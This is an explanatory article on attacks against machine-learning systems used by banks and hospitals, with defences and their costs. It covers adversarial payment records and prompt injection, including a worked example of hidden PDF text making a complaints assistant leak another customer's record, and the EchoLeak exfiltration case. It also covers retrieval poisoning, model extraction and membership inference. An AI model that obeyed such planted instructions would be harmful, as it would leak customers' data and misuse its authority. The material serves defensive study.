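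The random forest did less well on a set of 250,000 real payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half of them hidden, the program averaged a 46% success rate against the forest over its first 300 attempts, compared with 88% against the neural network. However, this dataset also consists of blended features, and the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled. Random forests did better than neural networks in most of these tests, but Cartella and colleagues' attack got its perfect score against a model made of decision trees, so trees are not safe from an attacker who can query freely.

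Zeng and colleagues describe other recent work that makes attacks easier. In one method, a neural network first learned which few features to change, reducing the number of queries by about 75% on two card-fraud datasets. In another experiment, attackers altered one or two transactions in a customer's history and succeeded more than 80% of the time without access to the model's internals. A borrower whose credit check includes their own spending might be able to use this kind of attack by making another purchase.

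### Trading models and altered news

A trading model may use data that other traders create. An exchange's order book lists unmatched offers to buy and sell, and anyone with an account and enough money can add to it. Zeng and colleagues describe a test in which an attacker added orders to 60-second samples of the book. The orders had to be for whole numbers of shares and fit a fixed budget, and the attacker couldn't change prices directly. All three kinds of forecasting model tested became less accurate. Expensive, thinly traded shares were harder to attack because the whole-share rule allowed only coarse changes.

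Tests that alter past prices are less realistic, because an attacker would have to move the real price at the right moment or tamper with the data on its way to the model. In one test, changing a single value in 30 days of Google share prices reversed a model's forecast for the next 14 days. Such an attack could still be hard to notice. When researchers attacked automated bitcoin traders using inputs prepared on imitations of them, the traders lost money, but their total reward often didn't reflect the loss. A firm that watched only this measure might have missed the attack.

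Outsiders can also attack some trading systems through news and social-media posts, because these systems use language models to judge whether a story is good or bad for a company. Zeng and colleagues list attacks that use homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes. An attacker might replace the Latin "a" in a company's name with the Cyrillic "а". A person would read the same headline, but the model would receive different symbols and might fail to connect the story with the company. The text contains no instructions, so this is an adversarial input, not a prompt injection. Software can easily convert most look-alike characters before the model processes the text, but this would not stop a false story written in ordinary letters.

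A company can also adjust the figures in its own accounts. In simulated reports, an attack designed to raise earnings per share and lower a standard indicator of accounting fraud, while keeping the balance sheet consistent, achieved both aims about half the time. The attacker needed the gradients of the models that would analyse the report. A real company that published such figures could be committing fraud, whether or not they misled a model.

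In health care, Simonetto and colleagues ran their attack on the records of about 92,000 intensive-care patients. The models predicted whether a patient would survive, and the attack tried to make patients who had died look like survivors. The most vulnerable model correctly identified 79.7% of the deaths before the attack and 5.3% during it, while another model's rate fell only from 77.5% to 60.9%. A hospital that used the first model to decide who needs urgent care could divert resources from the sickest patients. The attacker would need to change medical records or the devices that produce them, so the hospital's ordinary access controls matter as much as its choice of model.

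### Do real attackers calculate gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial inputs a low priority. In slides for a talk on the work, they report that a search of a public database of AI incidents found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients.

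They then studied a security company's working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found tricks known for decades.

This is good evidence of how criminals produce pages that a detector struggles to classify, but it is incomplete. The researchers saw only pages that the detector was unsure about, so a page that fooled it completely would not have been in the sample. Victims also can't report attacks to a database if they never discover them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, but other research supports it for network intrusion. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks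 on ML-NIDS* (2026), outsiders don't have the gradients of a working intrusion detector and can't query it, and the most practical attacks are simple changes that an attacker makes blindly.

In reply to Apruzzese and colleagues, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker doesn't need gradients if trial and error is easy, because they could try random changes, keep the best one, and repeat. Apruzzese and colleagues' own slides include an example from a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries. The third-placed team needed 608 and was the first to finish. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

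The thief in the four-feature example could find the £450 limit without any mathematics. Using five similar cards, the thief tries £800 and is refused, tries £400 and is approved, is refused at £600 and £500, and is finally approved at £450. The objection is a good reason to doubt that many criminals will copy the most sophisticated attacks, but a bank whose model has an easily found weak spot can lose the same money to a patient guesser. The yearly loss would depend on how many attempts criminals make and how much each success earns them.

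### Defences and their costs

Adversarial training prepares a model by attacking it during training. For each record, the developer looks for the altered version that the model handles worst, and then adjusts the parameters to handle it correctly:

Choose θ to minimise the average, over all training records x, of the largest L(θ, x′) for x′ in F(x)

The inner search makes training slower, and the results are uneven. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared more than 200 models on tasks from finance, health care and security. For the Lending Club data, the table gives the percentage of bad loans that each model caught:

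| Model | Ordinary training, no attack | Ordinary training, attacked | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training nearly solved the problem for the first two models, barely helped the third, and made the other two much worse. STG had been the most robust of the five before adversarial training. Neither the type of model nor the name of the defence predicts the outcome, so a lender has to test its own model. The table also leaves out honest applicants, so a model that rejected every application would score 100 in all four columns. A lender therefore also needs to know how many honest applicants the defended model rejects.

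Protection may also disappear when an attacker makes bigger changes than the developer planned for. On a task involving phishing addresses, Simonetto and colleagues allowed changes ten times as large as in their main test, and the accuracy of one adversarially trained model fell to zero. Accuracy stayed above 40% when the developers had also trained the model on artificial examples.

Certified robustness uses a proof, rather than testing, to show that no change within stated limits can alter a particular decision. If a disguise can lower the amount by at most £200 and the shop's rating by at most 0.2, it can reduce the four-feature score by at most 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. The original £800 payment scored 0.87, so its score cannot fall below 0.7, and the bank's refusal is certified within those limits. The proof is correct, but it doesn't cover the thief's disguises, one of which cut the amount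 by £350 and another the shop's rating by 0.6.

Neural networks need more elaborate proofs. In randomised smoothing, the developer adds random noise to many copies of a record and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, and the true share of noisy copies that get this answer is at least p (with p above one half), no change to the record smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) can reverse the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed distance is about 0.64. More noise can extend the guarantee, but it also makes fraud harder to distinguish from genuine payments, and the model may have to run hundreds of times for each decision. The method suits images better than payments, because payment records include whole-number counts and categories such as country, which cannot sensibly be changed by small random amounts.

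Query limits make trial and error harder. A bank can block a card after several refusals, look for the same pattern of attempts across many cards, and avoid telling the payer why a payment failed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a spam filter at Facebook whose first layers block large-scale attacks before most messages reach the more complex models. The filter also delays its verdict, so spammers have more trouble learning from it. A bank can't delay its decision while a customer waits at the till, and strict limits will block some honest customers who have typed the wrong code or are shopping abroad. Limits also do little against someone who has practised on a substitute model and needs only one attempt.

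A bank can also check for impossible records before the model scores them. A negative count of payments or an instalment that doesn't match its loan suggests an error or a clumsy attack. These checks are easy to run and would have caught many of Cartella and colleagues' early attempts, but they sometimes also flag mistakes in honest customers' records, which someone has to sort out. They fail against an attack that respects every constraint on valid records. Simonetto and colleagues found that tests which ignore these constraints make models look more robust than they are, because the altered records are invalid and count as failed attacks.

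Attackers can make false electricity grid data look plausible by keeping the meter readings consistent. Suppose one meter measures 100 megawatts entering a substation, and two others measure 60 and 40 leaving it. An attacker who changes the 60 to 80 creates an obvious error, because more power now leaves than enters. If the attacker also changes the 100 to 120, the figures balance again, and a model used to forecast load or find faults receives plausible but false data.

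Power grid operators often describe meter readings as z = Hv + e, where v is the state of the grid, H describes how the state determines the readings, and e is measurement error. They estimate v from z and then check how well the estimate fits the readings. If an attacker chooses a false change in state, d, and adds Hd to the readings, the usual least-squares estimate shifts by exactly d and fits as well as before. To do this, the attacker needs to know H and control every meter that the change affects. The operator can make that much harder by protecting a few well-chosen meters.

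## How can text planted in documents take control of a language model?

An adversarial input makes a model misjudge what it receives. A language model is also vulnerable to text it interprets correctly, because the text may contain an instruction that the model may follow.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

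p(next token | t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

If the invented bank uses a language model to handle customers' letters, the first 400 tokens of the model's input might be the bank's instructions, the next 50 an employee's request, and the next 700 a customer's letter. Nothing in the model's calculation prevents it from treating text in the letter as instructions. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give priority to the bank's instructions, but this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that overcomes it.

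Vassilev and colleagues compared this weakness with SQL injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is dangerous. The NCSC published his article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in December 2025. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. They send the database a fixed command, such as "find the customer with this surname", and supply the surname separately, so the database treats anything a visitor types only as a surname. A language model has no equivalent, because the instructions and the letter have to go into the same calculation.

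David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into misusing its authority. Organisations should therefore limit what the model can do, and if they cannot accept the remaining risk, they may need to use something other than a language model.

Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", named it after SQL injection. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) still describes the two as having the same underlying problem, the mixing of trusted and untrusted content. This is compatible with the NCSC's argument, which is mainly about the remedy. A security team that expects a complete fix may give a model more authority than it should have.

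### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, such as a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to ignore its rules and approve a refund. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text that someone else's model will process later. The victim is often the user, who may never see the text.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's chatbot. The chatbot could read the web page a user was viewing, and instructions on the page affected its behaviour even when the user could not see them. An attacker can also send the text by email, hide it in an image, or trick a user into pasting it. The text can be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

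A bank has other entry points for planted text, such as uploaded statements and records of past payments. Anyone who sends a customer a penny can write the payment reference that appears in the customer's records, though the reference field is usually short.

Greshake and colleagues listed possible harms, including data theft, fraud, distorted summaries and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They used worked examples to show that such attacks were possible, but did not report how often they succeeded.

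### From a complaint to a leak

Suppose the bank gives its complaints team an assistant that can process incoming email, look up any customer's records, send replies and issue refunds of up to £200. A criminal emails a complaint with a PDF attached. The criminal has written one paragraph of the PDF in white letters on a white page, asking whatever software handles the complaint to include another customer's details in the reply.

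An employee tells the assistant to deal with the morning's complaints. Software extracts the PDF's text without its colour and adds it to the model's input after the bank's instructions. If the model follows the hidden paragraph, it generates a request for the other customer's record. The records system grants the request because the assistant's account has permission to view every customer's record. The record is then added to the model's input, and the assistant includes it in the reply to the criminal.

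If the paragraph had contained an instruction to issue a refund, the assistant could have called its refund tool, and the payment system would have received a valid request within the £200 limit. In both cases the logs would show an authorised assistant using its own tools, so an investigator would have to compare each action with what the employee requested.

### EchoLeak

An assistant can leak data even if it has no tool for sending messages. Aim Security found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. An outsider sent an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email together with confidential material, and the instructions made it put some of that material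 into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then loaded the address automatically, sending the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

The attack got past a filter for injected instructions, another that removed outside links, and a list of approved web domains. Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and the details appeared in June as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Microsoft reported no known use of the flaw against customers.

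Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from a working product. That is doubtful, since Willison lists similar flaws in more than a dozen products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

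The same work describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not have appeared in the customer's network logs. A bank that uses a hosted assistant could miss such a leak even if it monitored its own computers closely.

### False documents in a retrieval system

Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the most relevant ones to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who can add documents to the collection can change the model's answers without giving it any instructions.

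Let Q be a question, D the collection, and E(Q; D) the k documents that the search software rates as most similar to Q. The attacker wants the model to give the false answer R. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, derived two conditions for a planted document P:

P is in E(Q; D ∪ {P}), so the search retrieves it

LLM(Q; P) = R, so the model gives the false answer when P is its only source

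A copy of the question would probably meet the first condition but not the second. Zou and colleagues therefore made each document from two pieces of text, one resembling the question and the other supporting the false answer. They planted five of these documents for each target question in a collection of 2,681,468 genuine ones. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attacker had no access to the search software or the language model. The method in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) needs only one document per question.

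The genuine documents give little protection because the model receives only the k highest-ranked documents. But the attacker has to guess roughly what someone will ask and get a document into the collection. At a bank, "Is this borrower close to bankruptcy?" is easy to guess, and news articles are easier to plant than pages in an internal policy manual. A filter that looks for instructions would miss a false article because the article contains none. Zou and colleagues tested paraphrasing and a check for improbable wording as defenses and found both insufficient.

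### Three dangerous permissions

Willison warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world in one agent. The complaints assistant has all three. If it could see only public information, the criminal would have nothing to steal. If it processed only text written by staff, the criminal couldn't plant the instruction. If it couldn't send anything out, the stolen record would stay inside the bank.

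Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of the three permissions in a session unless a person or another reliable check supervises it. Meta widens the first permission to include access to sensitive systems, and the last to include making changes, such as altering an account balance. The wider version suits a bank better because a criminal can profit from a false refund even if no private data is leaked.

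The bank could follow the rule by letting the assistant draft replies for employees to send. But planted text could still distort the assistant's summary of a complaint and lead an employee to approve a refund. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent this kind of misinformation.

### Why agents raise the stakes, and why approval may fail

A chatbot without tools can mislead its user, but the user still decides what to do. An agent may take many steps before anyone looks at the result, and each document it retrieves may contain new instructions. David C advises designers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

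Planted text is more likely to take control when the user's request is vague, such as "deal with this letter", than when it is specific, such as "pay £50 to this account". *AutoDojo* (2026) tested an undefended model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, on simulated banking tasks. Attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the user left the choice of action most open, and in 13.9% when the user specified everything.

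Requiring a person to approve each action can fail as a safeguard because people who see many requests may stop checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. During each session, the researchers replaced one routine permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

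Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic checker that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and bank staff might take more care with customers' money. But people in ordinary use also approved 97% of the agent's permission requests, while rejecting 39% of the plans it presented. Some of those rejections probably had nothing to do with safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The complaints team could, for instance, check every refund to a new account but not routine replies.

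### How often agents follow planted instructions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a test environment with simulated email, messaging, travel and banking applications. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In one banking test, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, while planted text contains an instruction to send money to the attacker. The banking tests combine 16 user tasks with 9 attacker goals, making 144 pairs. The whole environment had 629 pairs at first and has 949 in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Ordinary code checks whether the attacker succeeded, because planted text could also manipulate a language model acting as judge.

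In the original tests, an attack that correctly named the user and the model succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases. Getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. Many newer models resist these attacks much better. *AutoDojo* reports a success rate below 10% against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no added defence.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) reports that four newer models resisted all 105 attacks in the messaging part, where attacks on GPT-4o had succeeded 92% of the time. The results are not directly comparable because the newer models ran inside software that already kept untrusted text away from the main model.

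Even recent models differ widely in how often these attacks succeed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With additional safeguards off, the attacks succeeded in an average of 0.09% of attempts against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test shows that a current model can still be vulnerable, but it is weaker evidence about which company's product is safer, because the attacks were developed against an older Anthropic model and the test left out the protections in both companies' own browser tools.

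### Defences that make attacks less likely to succeed

Developers can defend against planted text by training the model to favour its operator's instructions, marking outside text as data, or filtering out suspicious text before it reaches the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) points out that these defences generally depend on what a model has learned, so they cannot guarantee security.

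Filters can also block harmless work. In *AutoDojo*, one filter stopped all the standard attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded in 13.2% of banking cases.

Willison considers a filter that catches 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, a criminal who sends 100 complaints has a 99.4% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent. A filter that catches one message will probably catch a near copy, but the criminal can learn from failures. A filter is still worth having because it stops careless attackers and gives the bank's security staff blocked attempts to investigate.

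### Defences that limit the damage

A bank can set permissions outside the model, where planted text cannot change them. David C recommends a rule from an online discussion involving Willison, that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The complaints assistant could then look up the complainant's own records but nobody else's, so the criminal would learn nothing new. The bank would have to verify who sent the complaint, and the assistant would need help to investigate a dispute between two customers.

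Another option is to choose which tools the agent can use before it sees any untrusted text. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% in Debenedetti and colleagues' tests. This defense fails when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as it did in 17% of their test cases. For example, an agent that has to pay a bill needs the payment tool.

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, controls how data moves through an agent. It uses two language models, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second extracts information from untrusted documents but cannot call tools. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may see it, and checks the bank's policies before each tool call.

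Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to pay an invoice that a supplier has emailed. The first model writes a plan to open the invoice, have the second model extract the amount, look up the supplier's account in the bank's register, and pay. Hidden text in the invoice cannot add another payment, because the first model never receives the invoice. But the text could make the second model report £9,000 instead of £2,000. The interpreter records that the amount came from an outside email, so a policy can require the amount to match the purchase order. Without that policy, CaMeL would carry out the plan as written and pay £9,000.

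CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data. The second summarised it and included the summary in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a wider set of tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with separate channels.

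These designs make agents less useful. *Language-Based Agent Control* describes a competing system that reduces an agent's permissions as it takes in less trusted data. To simulate the worst case, its developers forced the parts of the agent that handled untrusted text to follow any planted instructions. They ran 735 tests per model, with and without policies on data flow:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no policies | Attacks that succeeded, with policies | User tasks completed, no policies | User tasks completed, with policies |
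|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 42% | 0% | 71% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 37% | 0% | 76% | 42% |
| GPT 5.4 | 16% | 0% | 76% | 46% |
| Sonnet 5 | 27% | 0% | 67% | 40% |

The policies stopped every attack, even though the test assumed that the planted text had already fooled part of the agent. They also prevented the agent from completing a quarter to a third of all tasks. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks as the new system when both enforced policies. The new system's developers made this comparison themselves, on one part of AgentDojo. Peters-Gill and colleagues call CaMeL's performance loss comparatively modest, and found that the loss from their extended version tended to shrink with more capable models.

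Some of the drawbacks are unavoidable because CaMeL has to write its plan before it processes the documents. It therefore suits "pay this invoice" better than "do whatever this letter requires". It also checks policies one tool call at a time, which makes it hard to express a rule about the whole task, such as "review every frozen account before finishing". Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before it runs, but this may reject some safe plans.

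Designers often allow exceptions to keep such systems usable, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that reviewers most need to examine these exceptions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes two kinds. Endorsement lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, and declassification permits the release of restricted data. For example, if a supplier emails the bank a new account number, an employee might endorse it so that the agent can pay. The employee would need to confirm the number with the supplier through another channel, because an endorsed number passes the same checks whether it came from the supplier or a criminal.

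## How can a model be copied, made to reveal data or overloaded?

An attacker can plant instructions that make an assistant leak records it has permission to look up. A model's ordinary answers also contain information about its parameters and training data, which an attacker can collect by sending enough queries. An attacker can also overload the service with queries, because each one takes computing power and some take up an employee's time.

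### Solving for a model's parameters

Model extraction means rebuilding a model, or a close copy of it, from its answers to queries. Suppose the invented bank sells fraud scoring to online shops, and the service returns an exact probability of fraud for any payment a shop describes. The model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the total z into a probability s:

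z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Anyone who knows s can reverse the second step, because z = ln(s/(1 − s)). Each answer therefore gives one simple equation, and there are d + 1 unknowns: the d weights and b. With two inputs, three queries are enough:

| Foreign card? | Payments in the last 24 hours | Score returned | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1.0 |
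| 0 | 1 | 0.182 | −1.5 |

The first row gives b = −2. The second gives a weight of 1 for a foreign card, and the third gives a weight of 0.5 for each recent payment. The attacker can then work out that a foreign card with three recent payments scores 0.62, without asking the bank. A model with 20 inputs has 21 unknowns, so the attacker needs 21 queries, provided each one adds new information.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a range of logistic regression models by querying them. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies made the same decision as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so training a model on years of fraud investigations doesn't make it harder to copy. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less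 than 10 cents.

The method also works on small neural networks, though the attacker has to fit a copy to the answers gradually because the equations have no direct solution. For a network with 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. Decision trees need a different method. Each final branch often returns a distinctive confidence score, so the attacker changes one input at a time and watches for the score to change. Tramèr and colleagues set up a tree trained on 1,000 German loans on a commercial service, then copied it exactly from a separate account using 1,150 queries.

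### Rounded scores and yes-or-no answers

The bank could round its scores to two decimal places. If it returned 0.02, the true score could be anywhere from 0.015 to 0.025, and z from −4.18 to −3.66. But a score of 0.50 still puts z within 0.02 of zero, so an attacker can estimate z more precisely by choosing payments that score near 0.50. In Tramèr and colleagues' tests, rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the attack on logistic models. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still worked much better than an attack that used no scores.

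If the service returns only "approve" or "decline", the attacker can start with one approved and one declined payment and test the halfway point between them. Repeating this ten times locates the boundary to about a thousandth of the original distance. Each boundary point gives one equation, so a full copy of a two-outcome logistic model took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as with exact scores. A quicker method was to train a rough copy, query the points where it was least certain, and train it again. This reached 99% agreement after 827 queries. Neural networks needed about 108,000 queries for similar agreement, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that this would cost an attacker less than paying for the service.

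### Why a copied fraud model helps with evasion

A thief with a copy of the bank's model can test thousands of ways to disguise a fraudulent payment without risking a card, then submit only the most promising one. This copy, called a substitute model, doesn't have to be very accurate. Tramèr and colleagues describe an attack on neural networks in which a copy that agreed with the original only about 80% of the time was good enough.

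Even so, an ordinary card thief has little reason to copy the model. Each of the 827 yes-or-no queries would be a card payment, whereas the thief in the earlier example found a gap with five. Copying makes more sense for a group planning many frauds, or for a dishonest shop that can send the scoring service invented payments. The bank can limit each shop's queries, compare them with the shop's actual sales, and return broad risk bands instead of scores, though the bands would be less useful to shops that set their own thresholds. Retraining every three months also makes an old copy less accurate, but it doesn't necessarily close the gaps the copy revealed.

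### Imitating large language models

This method cannot recover the parameters of a large language model. At five queries per parameter, the rate used for the small neural network, a model with a billion parameters would need five billion queries, and most services return text without exact probabilities. Copiers instead use distillation, which means collecting the model's answers to many prompts and training another model to give similar answers. The new model has different parameters and resembles the original mainly on the kinds of task the prompts covered. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the benefits as uneven, with the largest gains in skills for which the copier has no training process of its own.

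AI companies reported several large copying campaigns in 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Google identified over 100,000 prompts in a campaign that apparently aimed to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini models in languages other than English.

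People copying a model particularly want its reasoning, the intermediate text it generates before its answer, which providers usually hide. Providers may send this text to the customer's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators of a campaign that began in July tried to extract the reasoning without breaking the encryption. In one method, they copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to write it out. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports a peak of 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users in two days. OpenAI hasn't published how many of these attempts succeeded.

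The evidence about who was responsible comes mostly from the companies making the accusations. OpenAI linked a core group of the July accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. Moonshot had already denied that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation. Anthropic says it used network addresses and details of the requests to trace the three campaigns against it with high confidence, but it also used the findings to argue for chip export restrictions that would hold back the same competitors.

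Both companies also report that their defences have improved. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers obtain by 90% to 99%. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal test in which attempts to recover hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against one version of a model and its safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against a later version. Outsiders have not confirmed either figure, and the companies can count only the copying they detect.

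### What this means for a bank or hospital that uses such models

Google considers distillation mainly a risk to developers and providers, since it does not usually threaten ordinary users' data or service. If a hospital uses a supplier's model to summarise letters, someone copying that model is mainly a commercial problem for the supplier. An organisation that offers its own model faces the risk itself. PYMNTS's *Google Warns Against Thieves Using APIs to Clone AI Models* quotes Google's example of a competitor copying a custom model for financial data analysis, and the invented bank's scoring service would be a similar target.

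Copying a model can also expose customers' data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes Anthropic's claim that Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. If the claim is right, those customers' text went to a company they may not have known was involved. People who copy models also buy logs of other people's conversations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A hospital that buys cheap access through a reseller should therefore find out where its patients' letters go and who keeps them.

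Defences against copying can inconvenience legitimate customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and that the company claims a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to individual requests, a hospital that sends 10,000 a day could have up to ten wrongly blocked. Anthropic has also restricted edits to earlier parts of a conversation, a technique copiers often use, so customers whose software makes such edits have to change it.

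### Finding out whose records were used

Membership inference means finding out whether a given person's record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients from its HIV clinic, membership would reveal a diagnosis. The attacker usually needs the person's record, or most of it, before starting.

The attack works because models tend to fit their training examples more closely than new ones. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, its loss on the record is −ln p, and the simplest attack treats any record with a low loss as a member of the training set. But this also flags non-members that are easy to classify. A fraud model, for example, will have a low loss on a routine supermarket payment whether or not the payment was in its training data.

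Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, avoid this by judging each record against its own standard. In their likelihood ratio attack, the attacker trains many imitation models on similar data, some with the target record and some without it, and compares their confidence with the real model's:

Λ = (probability of the observed confidence if the record was used) / (probability if it was not)

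Suppose that z, the same measure as before but for the record's correct label, averages 3 in the imitation models trained with the record and 1 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If the real model gives z = 3.5, then Λ = e³, so this result is about 20 times as likely if the record was used. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still describes the method as the state of the art, provided the attacker can train enough imitation models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) points out that this is often impractical for language models.

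Carlini and colleagues also argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of success. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 residents are in a hospital's training data, and an attacker tests everyone:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members identified (true positives) | 60% | 5% |
| Non-members wrongly identified (false positives) | 40% | 0.01% |
| Accuracy on equal numbers of each | 60% | 52.5% |
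| Residents correctly named | 600 | 50 |
| Residents wrongly named | 39,600 | about 10 |

Attack A has better average accuracy, but only 1.5% of the people it names are members, compared with about 83% for Attack B. Attack B finds few members, but it is reliable enough to expose those it does find. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Most earlier attacks did poorly on this measure, and their own attack was ten times as powerful.

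### Recovering the data itself

Some attacks recover the contents of training records. In one test, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. They copied it closely with 41,216 queries, then searched the copy for the image it most strongly associated with each person. This produced recognisable faces of all 40. Searching the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries.

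A language model can memorise passages word for word, especially if they occur many times in its training data. Training rewards the model for giving each next token a high probability, and it can only do this for an unusual sequence, such as an account number, by memorising it. An attacker can enter the beginning of a likely passage, such as the standard opening of a clinic's letters, and let the model continue. An attacker can also generate a large amount of text and pick out passages to which the model assigns a much higher probability than a different model does.

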